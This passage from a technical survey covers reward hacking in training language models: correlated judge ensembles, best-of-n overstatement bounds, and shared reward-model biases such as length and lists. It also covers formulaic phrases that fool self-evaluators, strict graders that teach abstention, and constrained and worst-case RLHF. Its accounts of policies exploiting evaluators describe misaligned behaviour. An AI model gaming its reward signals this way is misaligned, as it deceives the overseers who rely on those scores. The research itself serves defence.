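Independent judges would give a variance of $\sigma^2/J$. The correlated judges do only as well as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67 independent judges. Ten count as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation it can never exceed 2. With a correlation of 0.1, five judges count as 3.6, so finding judges with less similar errors can help much more than adding judges.

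The formula uses the correlation between errors, which can differ greatly from the correlation between scores. Two excellent judges give similar scores because both recognise good answers, even if their few mistakes are unrelated. Measuring the correlation between errors therefore requires some knowledge of the answers' true quality. Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families counted as about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44.

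### How selection amplifies the remaining error

Best-of-$n$ tends to select answers that the judges overrate, and Afrin and Shihab put a bound on this effect. They assume that the errors average zero over the candidate answers and have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. The score of the chosen answer then exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the averaged error if the errors are normally distributed.

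Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the system keeps the best of 64 answers. The bound describes the worst case, so the last two columns of the table add a typical one. They assume that true quality also has a variance of 1, is unrelated to the errors, and follows a bell curve, as the errors do:

| Scores used | Variance of the error | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
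|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Five independent judges | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Perfect scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |

The correlated judges reduce the bound only about 40% as much as independent judges would. Their bound for 64 answers equals one judge's bound for 12, so a designer who adds four such judges and then searches about five times as many answers is back at the original level of risk.

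True quality rises in every row of this table, although it eventually fell in the overoptimization experiments. The calculation assumes that errors keep the same spread and are unrelated to quality. Training can break both assumptions by moving the policy toward unfamiliar outputs, where all the judges may be wrong in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if, given what the search has already found, the errors still average zero and their spread stays limited. They acknowledge that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the judges.

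### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose every judge gives a short answer 5 points and a long answer 7. The long answer may be 2 points better, or the answers may be equally good and every judge adds 2 points for length. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the scores can determine which is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If $q$ is the true quality of an answer, judge $j$ gives it the score $q + e_j$ (leaving aside constants that affect all answers to a prompt equally). Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the candidates. Then

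$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

so a world with quality $q + h$ and errors $e_j - h$ produces exactly the same scores. Everything that a designer could compute from them is also the same, including their mean, their correlations and the disagreement between judges. Finding the shared error requires either a measurement from outside the panel or further assumptions about how the judges err.

Disagreement is particularly uninformative. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Then

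$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for an answer. The shared part is missing from the second formula. Rules that subtract a penalty for disagreement therefore respond only to the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

A designer can find the shared part of the judges' errors by subtracting an outside measurement of quality, such as a known answer or a careful human check, from each judge's score. The remainder is an estimate of that judge's error. But any error in the measurement enters every judge's estimate and can't be distinguished from an error that the judges share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, but an outside measurement with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate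 to 1.626.

Two outside measurements can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The designer estimates the averaged error once with each measurement, then computes the covariance of the two estimates. The measurement noise cancels on average because it is unrelated across the two estimates. In the simulation, the covariance was 0.623. Afrin and Shihab recommend measurements that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

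In their tests on real models, they scored answers from two small language models with four reward models from three families, and used a reward model from another family as the outside measurement. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because noise in the single outside measurement would make the reward models' errors look more alike than they are. With best-of-32, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but it reduced the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%.

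Another test used mathematics problems with known answers, which avoids noisy measurement. Selecting the candidate with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 candidates was correct for 37%. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average. None of the other aggregation rules reliably chose better answers than the plain average. The language model rarely solved these problems, and the test covered only 120 of them, so it can't rule out small differences between the rules.

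For open-ended questions, even choosing an outside measurement is difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of the panels. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the result of an audit would depend heavily on which one the designer trusted. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee based on outside measurements, but with 80 pairs of answers it gave no useful limit on the error. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

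### How much a different pretraining run helps

Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that the source of an ensemble's diversity matters. To make the 25 reward models of each size mentioned in the previous section, they first trained five copies of T5, a language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time. They did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

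The 25 models were similarly accurate on familiar data, but they often differed in which of 16 outputs they ranked first. On the Reddit and conversation tasks, two models with different pretraining ranked the same output first between 39% and 45% of the time, depending on the task and model size. Models that shared their pretraining did so between 55% and 70% of the time. Two random choices would match about 6% of the time.

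The ensembles had five members, which differed either in fine-tuning only or in pretraining too. The table shows how often the output they chose beat one from the untuned policy, using the mean of the scores. The system chose among 64 summaries or 32 replies:

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
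| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, using models with different pretraining more than doubled the gain from an ensemble. This is a large effect given how similar the models were. They all had the same design and learned from the same kind of text and the same comparisons. However, pretraining each model separately costs far more than fine-tuning.

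The difference was clearer under reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues loosened the KL penalty on the summary task from 0.03 to 0.01 and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. The score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained on a single 770-million-parameter reward model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 for those trained on an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning. It rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when the members differed in pretraining. But with 220-million-parameter reward models, loosening the penalty made all three kinds of policy worse.

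The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it probably shared some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a general language model as the judge instead.

A search for habits that none of the ensembles prevented found five. About half of the conversational replies became lists, compared with 8% in the human comparison data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the news task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, leaving fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

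All five members of each ensemble rewarded these habits. In the Reddit data, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model learned this preference. The training data contained no summaries as long as those the policy eventually wrote, so the models could not learn from it where the preference should stop. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can express uncertainty near its training examples, but that far from those examples all its members may wrongly extend the same trend.

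### Judges from different developers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether averaging over models from different companies, which might seem more independent than copies of T5, stops reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. They prompted an evaluator with each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and used the logarithm of its probability for "Yes" as the reward.

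Rentschler and Roberts trained a model using its own evaluations of its solutions as the reward. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as in training with an answer key. But when they trained the model for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring it the only logical conclusion.

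The next experiment averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The model again found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. One sceptical evaluator could therefore have lowered the reward a lot. But the model being trained was one of the four evaluators, so only three stayed fixed during training.

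Showing the evaluator a few correct answers worked better than using the extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts provided the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. When they provided 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that these problems anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness.

The size of the rewards may also help explain why 1% was enough. If the evaluator accepts nearly everything, two solutions might get probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, whose logarithms differ by 0.04. If it is given the correct answer, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01, whose logarithms differ by 4.6. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, so a problem with the answer shown could influence training over a hundred times as strongly as one with the answer hidden.

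### Which of a judge's errors reach new questions

A judge can also be too strict, and a model trained on its scores may learn the same strictness. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. They used 814 training runs to study which grader errors affect how the model responds to questions it never saw in training.

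With lenient judges, the models hardly learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. In one setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, could name 187 capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After training with one of these strict judges, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although none had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model could still give the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had answered "I don't know".

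The training set contained 750 questions. The model correctly named the capital of a former state on 12 of them, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether these few rejections caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama declined to name 31% of the unseen former capitals when they accepted all 12 answers, 85% when they rejected 4, and 97% when they rejected all 12.

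Other errors hardly spread at all. Yue and Vance compared the effect of each kind of error on training questions with its effect on new ones:

| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarding certain wrong answers with no visible pattern | 1% |
| Rewarding wrong answers that other judges reward less often | 9% |
| Rewarding wrong answers, including those that all the judges reward | 26% |
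| Rewarding wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

A model can exploit a judging error on new questions if it can detect when the error occurs. It can learn a general rule from judges that favour long answers or misjudge a certain type of question, whereas a wrong answer that they accept on one particular question earns reward only there. Judges are likely to share the errors that follow easily detected patterns, so shared errors are more harmful than their correlation alone suggests.

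The judges tended to reject the same correct answers about former capitals. Four judges from different developers scored the same answers to one set of questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. The models trained on this vote declined to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew.

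The vote was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a looser threshold, it rejected only 2 to 4 of the 12 correct answers, compared with 4 to 8 for single judges that let through as many wrong ones. Yue and Vance did not train with this looser vote. On the evidence above, it might have reduced the loss, but four rejections were enough to make Llama lose most of the category.

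The overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the problem. Models trained by strict judges gave up about as many answers they knew as models trained on equally frequent random rejections, but the lost answers were concentrated in particular categories. Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge before training by counting its rejections of well-known answers separately for each kind of question, and counting the model's "I don't know" answers the same way after training.

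### Two signals from the same model

Some methods use no outside judge and instead reward a model for properties of its own outputs. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested whether using two such signals, agreement and self-certainty, can prevent the collapse that occurs with one. They sampled seven solutions to each problem and rewarded each solution for agreement according to how many of the others reached the same final answer. They also rewarded a solution for self-certainty if it used words to which the model gave high probability, measured by how far the model's predictions were from treating every next token as equally likely.

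They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. The two signals failed in different ways when used alone:

- With agreement alone, accuracy on school mathematics reached 75.0%, then dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. The solutions grew long, but most ended in the same answer whatever the problem was.
- With self-certainty alone, the solutions shrank from about 990 tokens to 100 within 60 steps. The model produced short, predictable templates, and accuracy later fell to zero.

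Joarder and colleagues normalized the two rewards separately, as in GDPO, and gave them equal weight. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, but collapsed from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260, so the second signal delayed the failure but didn't prevent it.

Both rewards give a high score to a model that confidently gives the same answer every time, whether or not the answer is right. This shared fault is easy to miss because the rewards otherwise fail in different ways. The normalization may also have weakened the protection gained by combining them. Once all seven solutions to a problem agree, the agreement reward is the same for all of them, so only self-certainty affects training on that problem. The combined run did end in short templates, as the run with self-certainty alone had.

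To prevent the collapse, Joarder and colleagues also had to penalise changes to the probabilities of the 2% of tokens in each batch most responsible for making the model's outputs more uniform. With this penalty, the model kept 88.9% of its best accuracy through step 340, compared with 97.7% for a model trained with correct answers. Larger models kept more. The penalty limits how fast the policy changes but adds no information about which answers are right, so it may only delay the collapse beyond the end of the experiment. Each result comes from a single run.

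Yue and Vance had more success with agreement alone. They sampled 32 answers to each question before training and used the most common one as the answer key if it appeared at least 20 times. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned reward. None of the 18 runs in their main comparison collapsed, and on a 100-point scale, the models scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with a real answer key.

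One important difference is that they never recomputed the votes, so the model could not raise its reward by making its later answers more uniform. They also used a stronger KL penalty, fewer steps and much shorter answers, any of which might have helped. The fixed votes still contained the untrained model's mistakes. On one set of questions, where the model was often confidently wrong, the same threshold rewarded too many wrong answers, and the model scored 3.4 points lower than one trained with the real answer key.

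### When a majority is enough

More sources can guarantee a correct result if the designer can limit how many of them fail together. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives such a condition for an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. If the agent can learn a state's reward only by visiting that state, it may be unable to recognise a wrong reading. But some agents can also get readings of the same reward from other states.

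An agent can identify a state's true reward from $2q + 1$ readings if at most $q$ of them are corrupt and the rest are exact. At least $q + 1$ readings are then correct and agree, so they outnumber the corrupt ones even if those all give the same false value. With only $2q$ readings, the two groups can tie, so the agent needs three readings if one may be corrupt and five if two may be. If the correct readings contain small errors, the agent can take the median, which always lies within the range of the correct readings.

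This argument holds even if the corrupt readings aren't independent, as long as their number is limited. If five judges all favour long answers, all five give corrupt readings when they score a long answer, and the designer would need six judges without that preference to outvote them. A single reading that the designer knows to be correct would also be enough.

Diversity therefore helps to the extent that it prevents sources from failing on the same outputs. Using different fine-tuning seeds protects against errors that arise by chance in one training run, and using different pretraining protects against more of them. Using judges from different developers can reduce noise, but the experiments by Rentschler and Roberts and by Yue and Vance give little reason to expect it to remove the biases those judges share. A source that works in another way is more promising. For example, confident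 wording doesn't affect a program that compares the final number with a known answer.

Such a source still needs testing because it has its own faults. In Yue and Vance's study, the answer key compared text with short reference answers, and on one set of questions it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Four of the six Qwen2.5-7B models trained with it learned to answer "I don't know" to every question.

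## Using some rewards as constraints, and planning for the worst case

Adding rewards together always gives the policy a reason to increase each one, so if every source overrates long answers, the policy keeps writing longer ones. A designer can instead have the policy maximise one reward while keeping its average on each of the others at a chosen level. Another option is to look for the policy with the highest worst-case score across several plausible rewards.

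### How constraints set the weights

Let $J_0(\pi)$ be the policy's return on the main reward, $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_N(\pi)$ its returns on the others, and $\theta_i$ the level that reward $i$ has to reach. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi J_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \geq \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Unlike a gate, which withholds rewards from individual outputs, a constraint applies to the policy's average. The usual way to solve the problem is to turn it into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian, whose weights change during training:

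$$L(\pi, \mu) = J_0(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\big(J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big), \qquad \mu_i \geq 0$$

The weights $\mu_i$ are called Lagrange multipliers. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy on $L$ with the weights fixed, then updates each weight with a step size $\eta$:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - J_i(\pi))\big)$$

Suppose a model can answer a risky question fully, which scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, or cautiously, which scores 1 on both. The starting model does each half the time, and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.5. The designer wants the most helpful policy with an average safety of at least 0.8, so 80% of answers must be cautious. With $\eta = 4$, and with the policy fully trained after each change of weight, the run goes like this:

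| Round | Weight on safety | Cautious answers | Compared with the target | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 68 points short | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 97% | 17 points over | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 89% | 9 points over | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 80% | on target | 1.70 |

The weight settles at 1.69. Training with that weight fixed from the start would have produced the same policy, so the constraint just finds the weight. The designer only has to choose the constraint level, which is easier to discuss with other people than a weight that trades safety against helpfulness. AMRP, described earlier, also raises the weights of lagging rewards, but it has no level at which a reward counts as good enough.

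The step size affects whether the weight settles. With $\eta = 8$ it never does, and the share of cautious answers swings between about 65% and 95%. The share still averages the target of 80% over time, but no single policy along the way meets that target exactly. This is consistent with the standard theory, which guarantees that the averages converge but not that the final policy does.

### Stopping before a reward becomes misleading

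Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to limit overoptimization. They assumed that each reward is a useful guide up to some level, which they call its proxy point, and that pushing the reward past that point lowers true quality.

They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line that a person wrote. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as questions or instructions. They used the average of six other automatic measures in place of the true reward, three for similarity to the person's line and three for variety of wording. They chose these measures because overoptimization showed up in them, and didn't claim that the measures matched human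 preferences.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the data from all these runs to find the best pair of levels, and its peak was not at the two levels found separately. A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Suppose both rewards push the model toward the same stock phrases, and quality depends on the two reward levels $x$ and $y$ as follows:

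$$Q = x + y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$$

If $y$ is zero, quality peaks at $x = 0.5$, and if $x$ is zero, it peaks at $y = 0.5$. But raising both to 0.5 gives a quality of 0.25, no better than raising only one. Quality is highest, at 0.33, when both are one third. A level that is safe for one reward can therefore be too high once training also raises a related reward.

In the best-performing version, the main reward was closeness to the starting model, and the constraints held intent at exactly 0.48 and METEOR at exactly 0.23. The weight on an equality constraint can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. A version that only required the rewards to reach these levels did nearly as well, though its intent score drifted past the target. Both versions beat PPO with tuned fixed weights and a KL penalty. A third version maximised the two rewards subject to upper limits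 and did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They show one run in which its weights swung back and forth.

The levels had to be quite accurate. Setting both 10% too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but plateau at a lower value, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. Levels that took both rewards into account worked better than levels found for each reward separately. When training ran three times as long as planned, the constrained policy remained more stable than the one with fixed weights.

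Finding the levels took 10 training runs of 8 to 10 hours each on one GPU, and tuning the fixed weights took the same number of runs. A search algorithm that adjusts the levels within a single run took about 20 hours, and in one case it settled on a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Every version needs repeated access to some measure of true quality, and if that measure shares an error with the rewards, the levels will be wrong too. This could have happened here, because three of the six evaluation measures compare the output with the same human-written line that METEOR uses.

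Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints just move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The GPT-2 experiments support part of this objection. The method adjusted the weights automatically, but finding the constraint levels took as much work as finding good fixed weights. The evidence is also limited to two rewards and a small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later used the method as a baseline, but with only one learned reward model.

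### A limit on harm

When a score separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, designers can use that boundary as the limit instead of searching for one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained such a score for harm and used it to constrain a language model that was learning to be helpful.

Their raters first marked each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

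The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. An ordinary reward model's zero is arbitrary, so it can't provide a limit for harm. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a cost model $C$ with two extra terms in its loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful response, and $s$ is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The extra terms push the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. In the first round of training, the sign of the cost matched the raters' safety label for 95.6% of test responses, compared with only 55.4% without the extra terms.

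Ideally, every response would have a negative cost. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost $\bar C$ to a chosen value $c_{\max}$. They updated the weight $\lambda$ on cost through its logarithm, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - c_{\max})$$

In the last two rounds, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $c_{\max}$ was −3. If the weight $\lambda$ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which is above $c_{\max}$, one update raises $\lambda$ to 1.08. If the average cost is −5 instead, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92.

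The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that follows instructions, and ran three rounds of rating and training. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training prompts. Raters marked 53.1% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, but only 2.5% after the third round. In human ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual form of that scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. Some of the improvement must come from the new prompts and ratings rather than the constraint.

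Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by comparing the changing weight with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Even with weights of 1 and 2, the model improved less than with the changing weight. This is a little surprising, since in the earlier example a fixed weight could do just as well. Perhaps a value between 2 and 5, which they didn't test, would have closed the gap. With a large network, the order in which training emphasises the goals may also affect the final model.

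A limit on the average allows some bad responses if the rest are safe enough. For example, if 95 responses have a cost of −4 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies the limit of −3. The limit also applies to the cost model's scores, which can be wrong. A cost model trained on all three rounds classified 85.8% of responses correctly, so a policy could learn to produce harmful responses that the cost model misses. To prevent overoptimization, Dai and colleagues compared versions of the model from different points in training, partly through human ratings, and chose one that had not yet declined, rather than relying on the constraint.

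Later work has mostly kept the separate reward and cost models and changed how the constraint works. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian method can't guarantee safety and optimality together. It replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty:

$$\lambda \max(\bar C - c_{\max},\, 0)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the average cost is within the limit. In the earlier example with risky questions, this kind of penalty would hold the safety average at 0.8 with any weight of at least 1.69, while a smaller weight would leave the average below 0.8. The designer can therefore choose any large enough weight without having to find an exact value. The constraint still applies to the average, because enforcing it on every response would make training depend on the worst one.

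*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that constrain more than the average cost. HC-RLHF is designed to guarantee safety with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. Other work tries to reduce the training required. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has to train three models, and adapts a method that learns directly from comparisons. *Safe RLHF-V* extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a limit on the average cost, with the reward and cost models from the original project.

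### Maximising the worst return

Constraints assume that the designer knows what each reward is for. If several rewards are rival guesses about the same goal, the designer can put them in a set $\mathcal R$ and choose the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal R} J(\pi, R)$$

This differs from taking the minimum score for each output, as cautious ensembles do. Suppose there are three possible outputs and two candidate rewards:

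| Choice | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Output B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Output C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 2 on average | 2 on average | 2 |

Taking the minimum for each output selects C, which is worth 1. A policy that produces A and B equally often earns an average of 2 whichever reward is correct. This mix is better if the same reward is correct for every output and only the average matters. But half of its outputs are then worthless, so C is better if each output has to be acceptable on its own, as with medical advice.

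Fixed equal weights can't reliably produce this mix. They give both A and B an average score of 2, so a policy that always chooses A scores as well as the mix, although it earns nothing under reward 2. The same failure occurred in Shelton's example of the two loops. Training can instead move weight toward whichever reward currently has the lowest return, much as it adjusts Lagrange multipliers, while keeping the sum of the weights at one. The same calculation applies when each reward represents a different group of people.

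As with the minimum over an ensemble, the rewards need a common zero point. The result also depends heavily on which candidate rewards are in the set. Suppose the designer adds a third reward that gives −3 to A and B and 0 to C. The policy then always chooses C, even if the third reward has only a one in a thousand chance of being right, because the minimum doesn't depend on how probable each reward is.

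A designer can use data to decide which rewards belong in the set. A limited number of comparisons leaves the true reward uncertain, so *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) trains the language model against an adversarially chosen reward model rather than a single best estimate. The robot in inverse reward design also planned for the worst case among rewards sampled from its posterior.

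### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest another way to decide which rewards are plausible. Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to track the true goal in familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated under normal driving. But a trained policy could make a few cars wait at an on-ramp indefinitely so that all the others can drive faster.

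To make this precise, they start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = \rho > 0$$

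where the $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. It also doesn't count a policy as hacking just because it is mediocre. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

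Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be. Their method, ORPO, maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[(L-1)^2\big]$$

where $L(s,a)$ is how many times as often the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ as the base policy does. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions, while $\chi^2$ here also reflects which states the agent reaches. In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, ORPO prevented reward hacking better than penalties on action probabilities.

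Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make these correlated rewards the set for worst-case training. They rescale all rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Any reward that has a correlation of $\rho$ with the proxy can then be written as

$$R = \rho \tilde R + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

where $Z$ has the same mean and standard deviation but no correlation with the proxy. The proxy gives no information about $Z$, so the worst case is the $Z$ that gives low scores to whatever the new policy does more often than the base policy, except where the proxy accounts for the change. The guaranteed return is

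$$\rho\, J(\pi, \tilde R) - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

Suppose the base policy chooses equally among four routes. The proxy gives routes A and B a score of +1 and routes C and D −1:

| Policy | Return on the proxy | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed return, $\rho = 0.6$ | Guaranteed return, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 1 | 3 | −0.53 | 0.28 |
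| A and B equally | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Both trained policies have the same return on the proxy, but dividing the journeys between A and B is much safer. A true reward with a correlation of 0.6 must be high on average across A and B, but it can still be low for A alone. ORPO's formula also ranks the mix higher at $\rho = 0.6$, but gives it a value of only 0.2, because it penalises all movement away from the base policy, while the worst-case formula penalises only movement that the proxy doesn't explain.

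### Testing the worst-case method

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with ORPO in the same four settings and in a grid world about watering tomatoes. Their method had higher worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive returns on the proxy and true rewards. The language-model test used a network with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as a stand-in for the true reward. In that test, their method also had a higher worst-case return than an ensemble of reward models.

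The method maximises worst-case return, so a higher worst-case return is expected. The results on the true reward are more informative, and there the advantage was less clear. Another test sampled 1,000 rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic settings. The worst-case policy had the highest average return and the least variation over a wide range of levels. This is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case return because the sampled rewards were not all worst cases, though they still came from the kind of set that the method assumes.

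Some of ORPO's weakness came from its implementation. Both methods train a second network to estimate $L$, and the original version of ORPO trained it too little. As a result, the policy could escape part of the penalty for visiting situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network more improved ORPO's worst-case return. The formula gives no finite guarantee for situations that the base policy never reached, because the correlation provides no information about them. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded runs that reached these situations from their worst-case averages and reported separately how often this happened.

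They also tested a smaller set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In traffic, for example, the proxy's features were speed, smooth acceleration and distance between cars. This restriction rules out absurd rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy is most vulnerable to. Training on the smaller set gave the best worst-case returns when the features were right. When the evaluation used features missing from the proxy, such as commute time, that policy did worse, while the policy trained on the larger set lost little.

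### How large the set should be

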